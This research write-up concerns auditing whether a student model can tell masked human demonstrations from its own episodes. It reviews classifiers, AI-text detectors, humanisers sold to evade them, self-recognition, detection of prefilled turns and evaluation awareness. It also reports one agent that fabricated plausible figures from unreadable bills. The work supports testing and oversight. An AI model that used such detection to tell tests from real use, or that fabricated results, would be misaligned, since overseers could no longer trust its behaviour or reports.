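People and models differ in the substance of what they write, at least in peer review. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to say whether the point made in a review sentence came from a person, a model or both. The classifiers' scores fell from about 90% to about 60% after stylistic cues were removed by rewriting, but only the model-written sentences were rewritten, so the mask was one-sided. According to labels assigned by a language model, 83.1% of the models' points were generic or already stated in the paper under review, compared with 39.9% of the human points. People drew on outside knowledge in 28.0% of their points and models in 2.7%.

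An auditor can test style alone by replacing content words with placeholders, as Wang and Luo did with citations, numbers and technical terms. The auditor can test substance alone by reducing each step to a plain statement of what happened. Both kinds of clue count towards the result because the student can use both. Testing them separately still helps, because better rewriting can fix a difference in style, while a difference in substance may be the judgement that the mask has to preserve.

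### When people succeed more often

Suppose people complete 90% of the tasks and the student model completes 60%. A discriminator that labels every success "human" and every failure "model" correctly labels 90% of the human episodes and 40% of the model episodes, for a balanced accuracy of 65%.

If a discriminator can use the outcome of a task to identify the human demonstrations, this is a masking failure when the student can also see the outcome, for example because the last tool result shows that all the tests passed. If the outcome appears only in a grade that the student never receives, the auditor should keep the grade out of the discriminator's input. It is harder to decide what to do when only someone who knows the right answer can see the outcome. A discriminator with an answer key could then beat a student without one, so the auditor should report its score separately and give the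 main discriminators only what the student will have.

To find out how much of the discriminator's 65% accuracy comes from the outcome, the auditor can compare human successes only with model successes and human failures only with model failures. If the discriminator scores 50% within each group, the outcome explains the whole 65%. If it scores 60%, the mask has left other traces as well. The auditor still uses the score on all the episodes to judge whether the mask passes, as long as the student can see the outcome.

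Matching discards data. With these success rates, and if the two outcomes on a task are independent, 1,000 pairs of attempts include about 540 in which both succeed and only 40 in which both fail. The pairs in which both succeed will also tend to come from easier tasks.

Wang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. Their agents took 96.6% fewer actions than people over all the tasks and 96.4% fewer on the tasks that both completed. The agents succeeded much less often, and some might have given up early, but the difference in success explains almost none of the gap. The auditor must also check the results directly, because one agent in the study that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible numbers and delivered a normal-looking spreadsheet.

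### Splitting by person, task and date

The classifier two-sample test requires separate training and test episodes, but a random split is not enough if each person contributes many episodes. The peer review results suggest that people can remain recognisable after their text is rewritten, so a discriminator may learn to recognise the demonstrators it was trained on and learn little that applies to other people.

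In an invented example, twenty people each attempt the same 50 tasks, and the student attempts each task 20 times, giving 1,000 human and 1,000 model episodes. After masking, 12% of the human episodes contain a remark that people in general tend to make but the student never does. Another 48% contain only a habit unique to one demonstrator, such as putting the date in the name of every backup file. The student has none of these habits.

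| Split | Human episodes recognised | Model episodes recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% + 48% = 60% | 100% | 80% |
| By demonstrator | 12% | 100% | 56% |

If the data is split at random, the discriminator trains on examples from all twenty people and learns their habits. Splitting by demonstrator means training it on fifteen people and testing it on the other five, whose habits are absent from the training data, so only the common remark helps.

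The 56% shows how well the discriminator would do with new people. The 80% is also valid, because these twenty people are that easy to tell from the student. If they supply all the human data, the student will see their habits repeatedly during training and could learn them too. The auditor should report both numbers, and give more weight to the 80% if the demonstrators will stay the same.

Wang and Luo kept each reviewer's reviews on one side of every split, including the inner splits used to choose settings. An auditor can also rotate the groups so that every demonstrator is in the test set once. Episodes by the same person resemble each other, so 250 test episodes from five people are weaker evidence than 250 from 250 people. In that case, the earlier sample-size figures are too optimistic.

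Splitting by task also means keeping all attempts at a task, human and model, on the same side. Otherwise the discriminator can memorise the student's usual solution to a task and recognise it in the test set. Pairing the tasks prevents the discriminator from identifying human texts by their topics. This may have happened in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), where the human texts responded to 15 prompts and the model texts to 5,015. Of five classifiers, the one that only counted words had the lowest overall accuracy, 54% across thirteen sources, but was the best at identifying human texts, with an F1 score of 0.99. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how strongly it fitted human writing, but it may have learned the vocabulary of 15 essay topics instead.

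Software, recording tools and current events change over time, so if people worked in spring and the student in autumn, a version number could reveal the source. Both should therefore work during the same weeks, and the auditor can train the discriminator on the earlier episodes and test it on the later ones. Zou and colleagues chose older human data, reviews from before 2022, because those reviewers were unlikely to have had help from a language model. In the study of computer work by Wang and colleagues, 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI tools. Recording people now, without access to such tools, avoids both the difference in dates and the AI help.

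### Controls

Some comparisons should come out at chance, such as humans against humans. To run this one, the auditor randomly divides the demonstrators into two groups, treats one group as the model, and runs the whole test, still splitting the training and test data by demonstrator. The average accuracy over many such divisions should be close to 50%. The spread matters too, because if divisions among people often give 56%, then 56% against the model is weak evidence of a difference.

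In a model-against-model test, the auditor compares two batches of episodes from the same student. It helps to send one batch through the same recording and conversion steps as the human episodes. If a discriminator can then separate the batches, those steps have left a trace. A check like this would have exposed the line breaks in the abstracts that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined.

To check the procedure with shuffled labels, the auditor randomly reassigns "human" and "model" before training. The labels then no longer show who produced an episode, so the discriminator's accuracy on the test set should average about 50% over repeated runs. A higher average points to an error in the procedure, such as choosing the cutoff on the test episodes. Episodes by the same person resemble each other, so the auditor should swap the labels of a demonstrator's whole set with those of the matching model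 episodes.

A test that always returned 50% would pass all of these controls, so the auditor also needs a difference that the discriminator must find. A *planted trace* is a clue that the auditor adds at a known strength. The cleanest place to add it is the human-against-human comparison, after masking. If the auditor adds an otherwise unused phrase to 20% of one group's episodes, the TV from that phrase is 0.20, and a discriminator that finds it should score about 60%. The auditor can then try 10% and 5%, with enough test episodes at each strength, to find the weakest trace that the test detects.

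If the discriminator misses the planted trace, it would also miss a trace of the same kind and strength left by the mask, so a pass on the real data is no evidence that such a trace is absent. Finding the planted trace makes a pass more credible, but only for similar traces. A discriminator that finds a phrase may still miss a pattern of errors or an unusual order of actions, so the auditor should plant several kinds of trace.

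Voznyuk and Grabovoy came across a blind spot of this sort when they trained two language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on the abstracts with the telltale line breaks. RoBERTa scored at least 0.995, but DeBERTa scored only 0.687 to 0.773, because its tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model, discards line breaks and merges repeated spaces. An auditor using only DeBERTa would have missed the strongest trace in the data, though planting a few line breaks would have revealed the problem.

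The edit that plants a trace may leave marks of its own, so the other group needs a placebo, an edit of the same kind without the trace. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used one when they tested public detectors on machine-written abstracts. Without changing any words, they re-wrapped the lines to match human abstracts, and for the placebo they re-wrapped them to match machine abstracts. The human line pattern reversed 42 to 58 percentage points more of one detector's correct decisions than the placebo did.

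## Classifiers trained to separate the two sources

DeBERTa missed the line breaks that distinguished the human abstracts, although a simple check for two spaces in a row would have found them. A more advanced classifier can therefore miss what a simple one detects. The auditor should train several kinds of classifier on the same labelled episodes and keep the simple ones after adding larger ones.

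| Classifier | What goes in | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface counts and metadata | Length, number of actions, headings, pauses, timestamps | Differences in size, layout and pace | Wording, meaning, and anything nobody thought to count |
| Word and n-gram models | How often each word or short phrase occurs | Favourite words and phrases | Meaning, and any order longer than a phrase |
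| Fine-tuned encoders | The text in order, often only the first 512 tokens | Word choice in context, tone, some content | Whatever lies past the limit or gets lost in the tokenizer |
| Fine-tuned large language models | Much longer texts, including tool results | Also how the steps of an episode fit together | Traces too rare to learn from the training episodes |

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. An *encoder* is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing network further on a new task.

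The simple classifiers need few episodes and make it easy to see which trace revealed the source. For the recordings of computer work described earlier, a count of actions would probably be enough. A word model uses every word as a feature, so the auditor doesn't need to list suspicious features. But it mostly misses unusual orders of actions, because "ran the tests, then edited the file" has almost the same features as the reverse. Encoders use word order, but a 512-token limit may restrict them to the opening of a long episode. To detect traces spread over a whole episode, such as consistent British spelling, the auditor needs a model that can process all of it.

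### Telling language models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, compared most of these classifiers on the same texts. They gave the same prompts to several models and collected 11,000 responses from each, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Each classifier had to identify which model wrote each response. With five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), the best classifier was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. For pairs of these models, its accuracy was between 97.2% and 99.9%.

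The experiment contains no human text, so the 97.1% does not predict how well a classifier would separate people from a model. Texts by different people also resemble each other less than texts by one model do, as Smith and colleagues found. The classifiers' relative performance may still carry over to an audit.

| Source of the texts | Guessing | Word and phrase counts | ELMo | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 | LLM2vec |
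|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 20% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
| Four instruction-tuned models | 25% | 83.7% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Four base models | 25% | not reported | 69.8% | 66.0% | 67.9% | 80.2% | 87.3% |

The four instruction-tuned models are smaller open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the base models are the same models before they were trained to follow instructions. LLM2vec is a large language model converted into an encoder.

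Accuracy does not rise at every step. T5 did worse than the older ELMo on all three groups, and BERT did worse than ELMo on the base models. On the chat models, the four older networks were within 1.6 percentage points of each other. The choice of network mattered more on the base models, where LLM2vec beat BERT by 21 points. Base models are harder to tell apart than chat models. A good mask should also make human and model episodes harder to tell apart, so an audit is probably closer to the base-model test than the chat-model test.

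Other studies confirm that a newer network isn't always a better discriminator. Smith and colleagues tried three sizes of DeBERTa on texts from people and twelve models. Accuracy rose with size, from 58% to 61% to 65%, but the older BERT reached 71%. An auditor should therefore measure a discriminator's strength, for example with planted traces, rather than infer it from the network's size or age.

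Sun and colleagues' classifier improved with more training data up to about 10,000 texts. With only 10 texts, it identified the instruction-tuned models 40.3% of the time. If each human episode takes an hour, producing 10,000 would take one person about five years of full-time work. Classifiers in a real audit will therefore usually have too little training data, and their scores will understate what a better-trained discriminator could do.

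Longer inputs also helped, up to about 256 tokens. But a single token was enough for about 50% accuracy on the chat and instruction-tuned models, because they tend to open their responses differently. GPT-4o often began with "certainly", and Claude often referred back to the prompt with phrases such as "according to the text". An auditor can check for this kind of trace with little effort by training a classifier on the first few words of each episode.

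### What survives editing

Sun and colleagues then changed the texts to see which differences the classifier used. They asked the instruction-tuned models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, which lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%.

They also edited finished responses and trained new classifiers on the results:

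| What the classifier received | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Text without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting alone, with the text blanked out | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
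| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Classifiers still identified the chat models with 88.9% accuracy after the words were shuffled, so word choice alone distinguishes the models well. It can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 91.8% after translation into Chinese, which removes every English word. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in content. They describe GPT-4o as giving long explanations with background and Claude as keeping to the main points.

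The paraphrases are the closest match to an audit in this study, because GPT-4o mini rewrote the responses of all five models, just as a two-sided mask would send human and model episodes through the same rewriter. The paraphrasing failed badly as a mask, at least for hiding which model wrote a response. The summaries hid much more, but a mask cannot rely on deleting detail, because a summary of a demonstration is of little use to a student that has to learn the individual actions.

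### One model under different settings

Accuracy was much lower when all the texts came from one model. Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer prompts using four sampling methods, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. The classifier scored between 50.0% and 59.6% when telling two methods apart. It scored 37.9% when telling apart five temperatures, which are settings that control how random the choice is. They call this only marginally better than the 20% expected from guessing, though it is nearly double.

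These low scores partly reflect the limits of the classifier. Greedy decoding, one of the two methods, always picks the most probable token, so it gives one fixed response to each prompt. Anyone with the model and the prompt could generate that response again and compare. A long response sampled at random would almost never match it, so this check would separate the two methods almost perfectly, apart from small numerical differences between computers, whereas the fine-tuned classifier scored only 59.6%. A student can also use its own probabilities this way, so a trained classifier's near-chance score on the student's episodes is less reassuring than it seems.

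The classifier had intermediate accuracy on models from one family. It identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written a response 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Training on the same data also makes models more alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they trained two copies of Qwen, one on Llama's responses and one on Gemma's, a classifier could separate the copies with 98.9% accuracy. Models evidently pick up the patterns of the text they are trained on. A student's output will therefore keep changing as it trains on masked human episodes, so the auditor needs new model episodes at each stage of training. The ChatGPT experiment does not show that a student becomes indistinguishable from its demonstrators, because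 Sun and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with each other and not with ChatGPT.

### Trained classifiers and human judges

Asking colleagues whether they can tell the episodes apart is probably a weak test of a mask. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2025) found that people are poor at telling human answers from AI answers. They collected answers to six short language and vision tasks from 636 people and 37 AI models, and showed the answers one at a time to 1,916 human judges. They also trained support vector machines, which are simple classifiers that find the best boundary between two groups of points. For the language tasks, the points were embeddings of the answers.

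| Task | Balanced accuracy of human judges | Balanced accuracy of trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 57% | 78% |
| Holding a conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Naming three objects in an image | 58% | 81% |
| Looking around an image (eye movements) | 57% | 80% |

The classifier did this well even though it judged captions without seeing the images and conversations one sentence at a time, while the human judges read whole conversations. *Can You Spot the Bot?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the classifier caught 91% of the machine answers in a word-association task and people caught 47%. People did better only at judging whether a human or a machine had named the main colour of an image.

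Much of the classifier's advantage over human judges came from training. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only as many examples as the judges received in a training session (40 for captions), people did better on captions and about equally well on conversations, while the classifier still did better on word associations, objects and eye movements. The classifier also did worse on models it had not seen in training, and was slightly less accurate than people on conversations from those models. This is a reason to train an audit's classifier on episodes from the actual student.

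Human judges and classifiers also differed in which models they found hard to detect. In the conversation task, an older chatbot called Blenderbot was the hardest model for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Adjusting a mask until human readers can't see a difference may therefore not remove any of the differences that a classifier uses.

People did far better when they could ask questions. In a live version of the conversation test, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo and always identified both correctly, even when the researchers asked the human participants to imitate a machine. Imitating a machine resembles Hugh's task in Christiano's game, and the result suggests that people cannot easily mask themselves by intuition alone. It applies only partly to masked demonstrations, because a student cannot question the person behind an episode, and response times may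 have helped the judges. Another group tried the live test with Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards switched off, and made some errors.

### People and models in written text

Classifiers also separate people from more recent models in ordinary writing. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), BERT separated human and model-written replies on social media with at least 85% accuracy for every model and platform, even though the researchers had tuned the models to sound human. By the earlier formula, 85% means a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.70. The replies hardest to detect came from models without instruction tuning, so much of the detectable difference may come from the training that turns a model into an assistant.

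Geng and colleagues had language models polish abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the original and polished versions have the same content. Four classifiers sorted the abstracts into seven groups: the originals and six groups of polished versions. LLM2vec was right 72.6% of the time and GPT-2, the weakest of the four, 56.4%, compared with 14% for guessing. Each classifier mistook between 16% and 31% of the originals for polished versions.

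Geng and colleagues did not train a binary human-or-model classifier, but the precision and recall of their seven-way classifiers show how well those separate the two sources. With the six model groups combined, LLM2vec classified 84% of the real abstracts correctly and 2% of the polished ones as real, a balanced accuracy of 91%. BERT's balanced accuracy was 83%. A one-sided mask could leave a trace that classifiers detect this accurately.

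Fine-tuning a model to write like people removes part of the difference between its writing and theirs. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports a simple statistic for social media posts, based on how highly a measuring model ranks each token in a post. The AUC was between 0.77 and 0.97 for ordinary models, depending on which model wrote the posts and which measured them, and between 0.48 and 0.77 for fine-tuned models.

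The AUC was usually highest when the measuring model was also the one that had written the text. For text from one fine-tuned version of Llama 1B, the AUC was 0.77 when measured with that same model, 0.57 with GPT-2 and 0.50 with Llama 8B. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in word associations, where a classifier using a model's own embeddings recognised that model's answers almost perfectly. An auditor with only outside classifiers could therefore report chance-level performance on text that the student would recognise, so the series of discriminators has to include the student itself.

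### Detectors and disguised text

An AI-text detector is a classifier that a company or research group has already trained for use on any text. Detectors are convenient for an audit because the auditor needs no human episodes to train them. But they have usually learned to recognise ordinary model output, and can misclassify disguised text.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts. It also ran AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" sold for evading detectors. Each detector missed more than 96% of the humanised rewrites. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts as AI-written and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, although the companies advertise false-positive rates below 1%. The originals date from 2023 to 2025, so some of the flagged abstracts may have been written with help from AI.

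Both detectors thus flagged the originals more often than the humanised text. Their balanced accuracy was below 50%, but the two sources could still be distinguishable. If the originals were really human, reversing Pangram's labels would give a balanced accuracy of about 55%, and therefore a TV of at least about 0.11. An auditor who only looks for scores above 50% would miss this difference. The simplest remedy is to use separate labelled episodes to choose the direction of the detector's score as well as its cutoff.

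*Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) found that paraphrasing text from DeepSeek significantly lowered the detectors' accuracy. In the same study, QuillBot and Copyleaks produced no false positives, while Content Detector AI produced the most. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) sets the cutoffs of open-source detectors using conference reviews from 2013 to 2015, which humans certainly wrote.

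Paraphrasing lowered the performance of Sun and colleagues' classifiers by only about six percentage points, far less than the humaniser lowered the detectors' performance. The tasks differ, since Sun and colleagues' classifiers distinguished models from each other while the detectors distinguished people from models. A humaniser also tries to evade detection, which an ordinary paraphraser does not. But Sun and colleagues also trained their classifiers on paraphrased text. A student in training will see many masked episodes, so the auditor should train the classifiers on many masked episodes too. Results from a ready-made detector that was never trained on masked episodes are weak evidence of what the student could learn.

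Humanisers also make poor masks because they change the content. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) examined 363 texts from 11 commercial tools. All the tools altered specified facts or quotations in a large share of the documents, mostly by rewording quotations. Ten of the 11 tools exceeded the paper's 20% threshold even when only numbers and names were counted. In a demonstration of computer work, a changed number or file name could break every later step.

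### People and agents in multi-step tasks

Research on web security comes closer to classifying whole episodes, because websites want to know whether a visitor is a person or an AI agent. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where 56 students and seven browsing agents carried out the same three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Each agent made about 1,000 attempts. The researchers recorded 50 features of behaviour, such as the time between keystrokes, and 418 features of the browser and computer. They then trained a classifier built from decision trees.

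The browser features were of limited use because several agents shared the same browser set-up, but behaviour distinguished the agents from people and from each other. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, repeatedly deleted and retyped it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Others scrolled in sudden jumps. The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that agents generally use the keyboard more than the mouse.

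*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) compared human sessions, simulated bots and 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser, using 17 features of mouse, keyboard and scrolling activity. Three kinds of classifier, each trained ten times, all identified the agent with an F1 score of 1.000. The rate of mouse events and the share of clicks with no mouse movement before them were together enough to find every agent session.

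The test was less fair than the one with the students because a classifier could have learned to recognise the task. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while Claude did ordinary web tasks such as filling in forms and reading pages. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result mainly to Playwright, the program that carried out Claude's clicks, because it does not produce the stream of small events that a physical mouse does. Replaying recorded human mouse movements did not hide the agent because the automation program still left its own pattern of events.

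When trained only to separate people from simple bots, a small neural network labelled 39.1% of agent sessions as human and a random forest labelled 30.0%. Adding agent sessions to the training data solved the problem. A discriminator trained on episodes from some other AI system could likewise miss differences between the two sources, leaving the auditor falsely reassured.

Much of this evidence depends on detailed recordings, which a student may never see. If actions from both sources appear simply as "click the Submit button", the student sees neither the mouse track nor the clue in Playwright's events. Other clues would survive. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies browser agents with 41 features, including how many links they follow, how often they click near the top of the page and how far they scroll before leaving it. Any record that lists the pages visited still shows the number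 of links followed, and a mask cannot change that number without changing what the demonstrator did.

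## Prompted models and the student itself as discriminators

Training a classifier takes many labelled episodes, half of which have to come from people. A strong language model can act as a discriminator without training, because the auditor can show it an episode and ask who produced it. The model can also quote the passages that revealed the source. But a model that answers at chance when asked may still be able to learn to tell the sources apart. The auditor should therefore also test the student in ways that do not depend on its answers.

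### Ways to ask

The simplest prompt contains one episode and a yes/no question, such as "Did an AI model produce this?" This prompt best matches the student's situation, because the student sees episodes one at a time.

In a forced choice, the discriminator sees two episodes on the same task, one from each source, and must pick the one a model produced. This is usually easier than judging a single episode because the discriminator can compare the two, so accuracies on the two tests are not directly comparable. The best possible discriminator picks the episode with the higher likelihood ratio, so its accuracy on random pairs equals its AUC on single episodes. By the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, 70% accuracy on pairs implies only that the total variation distance (TV) is at least 0.23, while 70% balanced accuracy on single episodes implies that it is at least 0.40.

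The auditor can also put a few labelled examples in the prompt. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of cognitive abilities, does this in its self-recognition task. The prompt gives the model one text by "Entity 1" and one by "Entity 2". The model must identify which entity is itself, then match two new texts to the same entities. In an audit, the examples show the discriminator what masked episodes look like, which it could not otherwise learn. The examples should come from demonstrators and tasks that do not appear in the test.

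Prompted models often discriminate better when they reason before answering. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had supplied its wording. The models were prompted to list observations, each with a quotation and whether it suggested a person or an AI, and then to weigh the evidence. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose by more than 10 percentage points.

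The quotations suggest which traces to look for, but they may not have decided the model's answer. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was written before language models existed. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on ideas and at most four on prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. To find out whether a quoted trace matters, the auditor has to remove it and run the prompt again.

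### From answers to an AUC

Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) took the probabilities of two possible answers and divided one by their sum to get a score. If "yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "no" has 0.90, the score for "yes" is 0.06/0.96, or 0.0625.

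The AUC depends only on how these scores rank the episodes. Suppose a discriminator is asked whether a model produced each episode, and it gives three model episodes scores of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.20, and three human episodes scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. The answer is "no" every time, so an auditor who recorded only the answers would measure a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as chance. But if each model episode is paired with each human episode, the model episode scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

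When a provider does not reveal token probabilities, the auditor can ask the model for a number between 0 and 1, as Desai and colleagues did, or ask it several questions and average the answers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models can recognise tests, used up to five questions per transcript. Five yes/no answers give only six possible scores, so many episodes tie.

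In a forced choice, many models favour an option because of its position. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two texts, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. They corrected for this by asking twice, once in each order, and averaging the two confidences. For example, a model might give the human episode a 92% probability of being the human one when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. It picks the first episode both times, but the average of 55% slightly favours the right answer. Discarding contradictory pairs would lose this information.

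### What prompted models can detect

An inverted Turing test uses an AI as the judge. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 transcripts of 500 earlier Turing tests, half with human witnesses and half with AI witnesses. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, compared with 64.8% for the people who had questioned the witnesses live. GPT-4 judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 70.9% of cases, but judged real people to be human in only 34.8%.

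As with Pangram's verdicts on humanised abstracts, scores this far below chance still reveal a difference. Reversing GPT-4's answers would have made about 64% of them correct. In a further test on 50 transcripts, GPT-4's prompt included the earlier transcripts and its own verdicts. Its accuracy rose to 58% without being told the right answers, though with so few transcripts this is still compatible with chance. The AI witnesses were told to pass as human, whereas an audit disguises the human side, so the direction of the error may not carry over.

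Newer models do much better. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on 860 documents with various combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. GPT-4o (2024) judged the source of the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) did so 94% of the time. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability across the 61 models that had a capability score.

The documents with AI-written prose are the most relevant to masking. A model wrote, rewrote or polished all of them, but a person supplied the ideas for some. The last column below averages the accuracy on these two kinds.

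| Discriminator | AI ideas recognised | Human ideas recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.2% | 99.3% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.3% | 96.6% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 95.9% | 92% |
| IdeaLens, a trained detector | 83.8% | 93.4% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.2% | 65.0% | 74% |

A balanced accuracy of 94% implies a TV of at least 0.88. A careful two-sided mask would probably do better than these rewrites, because some were very light (the lightest version in one benchmark changed a median of 2% of the words) and the fully AI-written texts did not go through a second rewriter. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence from peer reviews that rewriting leaves much of the substance recognisable.

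A model may also recognise the individual demonstrator. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, whose text and authorship had never been public. Recognition depends on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen in training. Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2% of the authors it had rated as completely unknown to it. A student that recognises a demonstrator can identify the episode as human, so people with little published writing are safer demonstrators. Rewriting the text with AI helps only partly, because clues in the content remain.

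### Recognising one's own text

The auditor can ask the student the same questions, or ask whether it wrote the episode itself. In 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were shown pairs of news summaries, one their own and the other by a person or another of the three models, and had to pick their own. All three did better than chance, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Human summaries were the easiest to tell from the models' own.

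In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that the model's success at recognizing its own texts came partly from length, because it usually wrote more than people did. After they trimmed the texts to equal length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could still tell its own texts from human ones, but could hardly tell them from other chat models' texts.

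Ackerman and Panickssery also showed the chat model one text at a time and measured how often it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human one. It scored between 52% and 66% on four datasets, while its base model stayed within two points of 50% on all of them. They think the chat model learned to recognise its own output from its experience in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

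A larger model from the same family gave much clearer results. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered yes to "Did you write this?" with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence summaries and near zero for human ones, though with only about 30 summaries per condition. The probability fell to 0.05 for summaries the model had written as a pirate. The question therefore partly measures how much a text sounds like the default assistant. A student might deny writing a masked model episode and still identify it as model-written, so the auditor should also ask whether the source was a human or a model.

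Other studies have found little or no self-recognition. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that models picked the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, a tenth of them written by each model. Always answering "no" to "Did you write this?" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. When the models had to name the author from a list, they were right about 10% of the time, which is chance, and nearly always named a GPT or Claude model.

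The way the models answer may explain part of this failure. GPT-5 almost never claimed to have written a text, and in one case it reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores but no AUC, so their results do not show whether a model that kept answering "no" still gave its own texts a slightly higher probability of being its own. Their texts also all came from AI models, whereas an audit only requires the student to tell human episodes from its own, which was the easier comparison in both 2024 studies.

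Work on *prefills*, text that someone else inserts into a model's own turn, is closer to the case of a student looking back over an episode. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the assistant's turns in existing conversations and asked 14 models about them. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, distinguished original turns from replaced ones with an AUC of 0.80. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. So if a student works through a human episode without comment, that is no evidence that it failed to notice.

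Detection rates depended heavily on the prompt. In another experiment, the inserted text was reasoning that argued against the model's usual preference, such as blockbuster games over indie games. Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 35% of these insertions with the standard question and 95% with the most effective prompt. Anthropic's models were much more likely to detect the inserted reasoning when a different AI model had rephrased it, and less likely when it imitated examples of the target model's own responses. A mask that makes human episodes sound like the student may therefore work better than one that makes them sound like another model.

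Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also tested complete software-repair episodes and found that models relied on misleading clues. Some were more likely to claim an episode as their own if the repair had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 cited formatting tags that the recording software had added to another model's messages and that were visible only in the raw data. It recognised its own repair episodes well but was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, so a pass on one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

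### Telling tests from real use

Researchers also ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, to measure what is called *evaluation awareness*. As in an audit, the model is given a whole transcript and has to infer a hidden fact about its origin. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the AUC across nine frontier models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

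Li and colleagues then collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and tried twelve models as judges. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78–0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |

These figures are probably higher than the same models would reach on masked episodes. Tests and real use involve different tasks, such as short exam questions in tests and long coding sessions in real use, whereas a fair audit gives both sources the same tasks.

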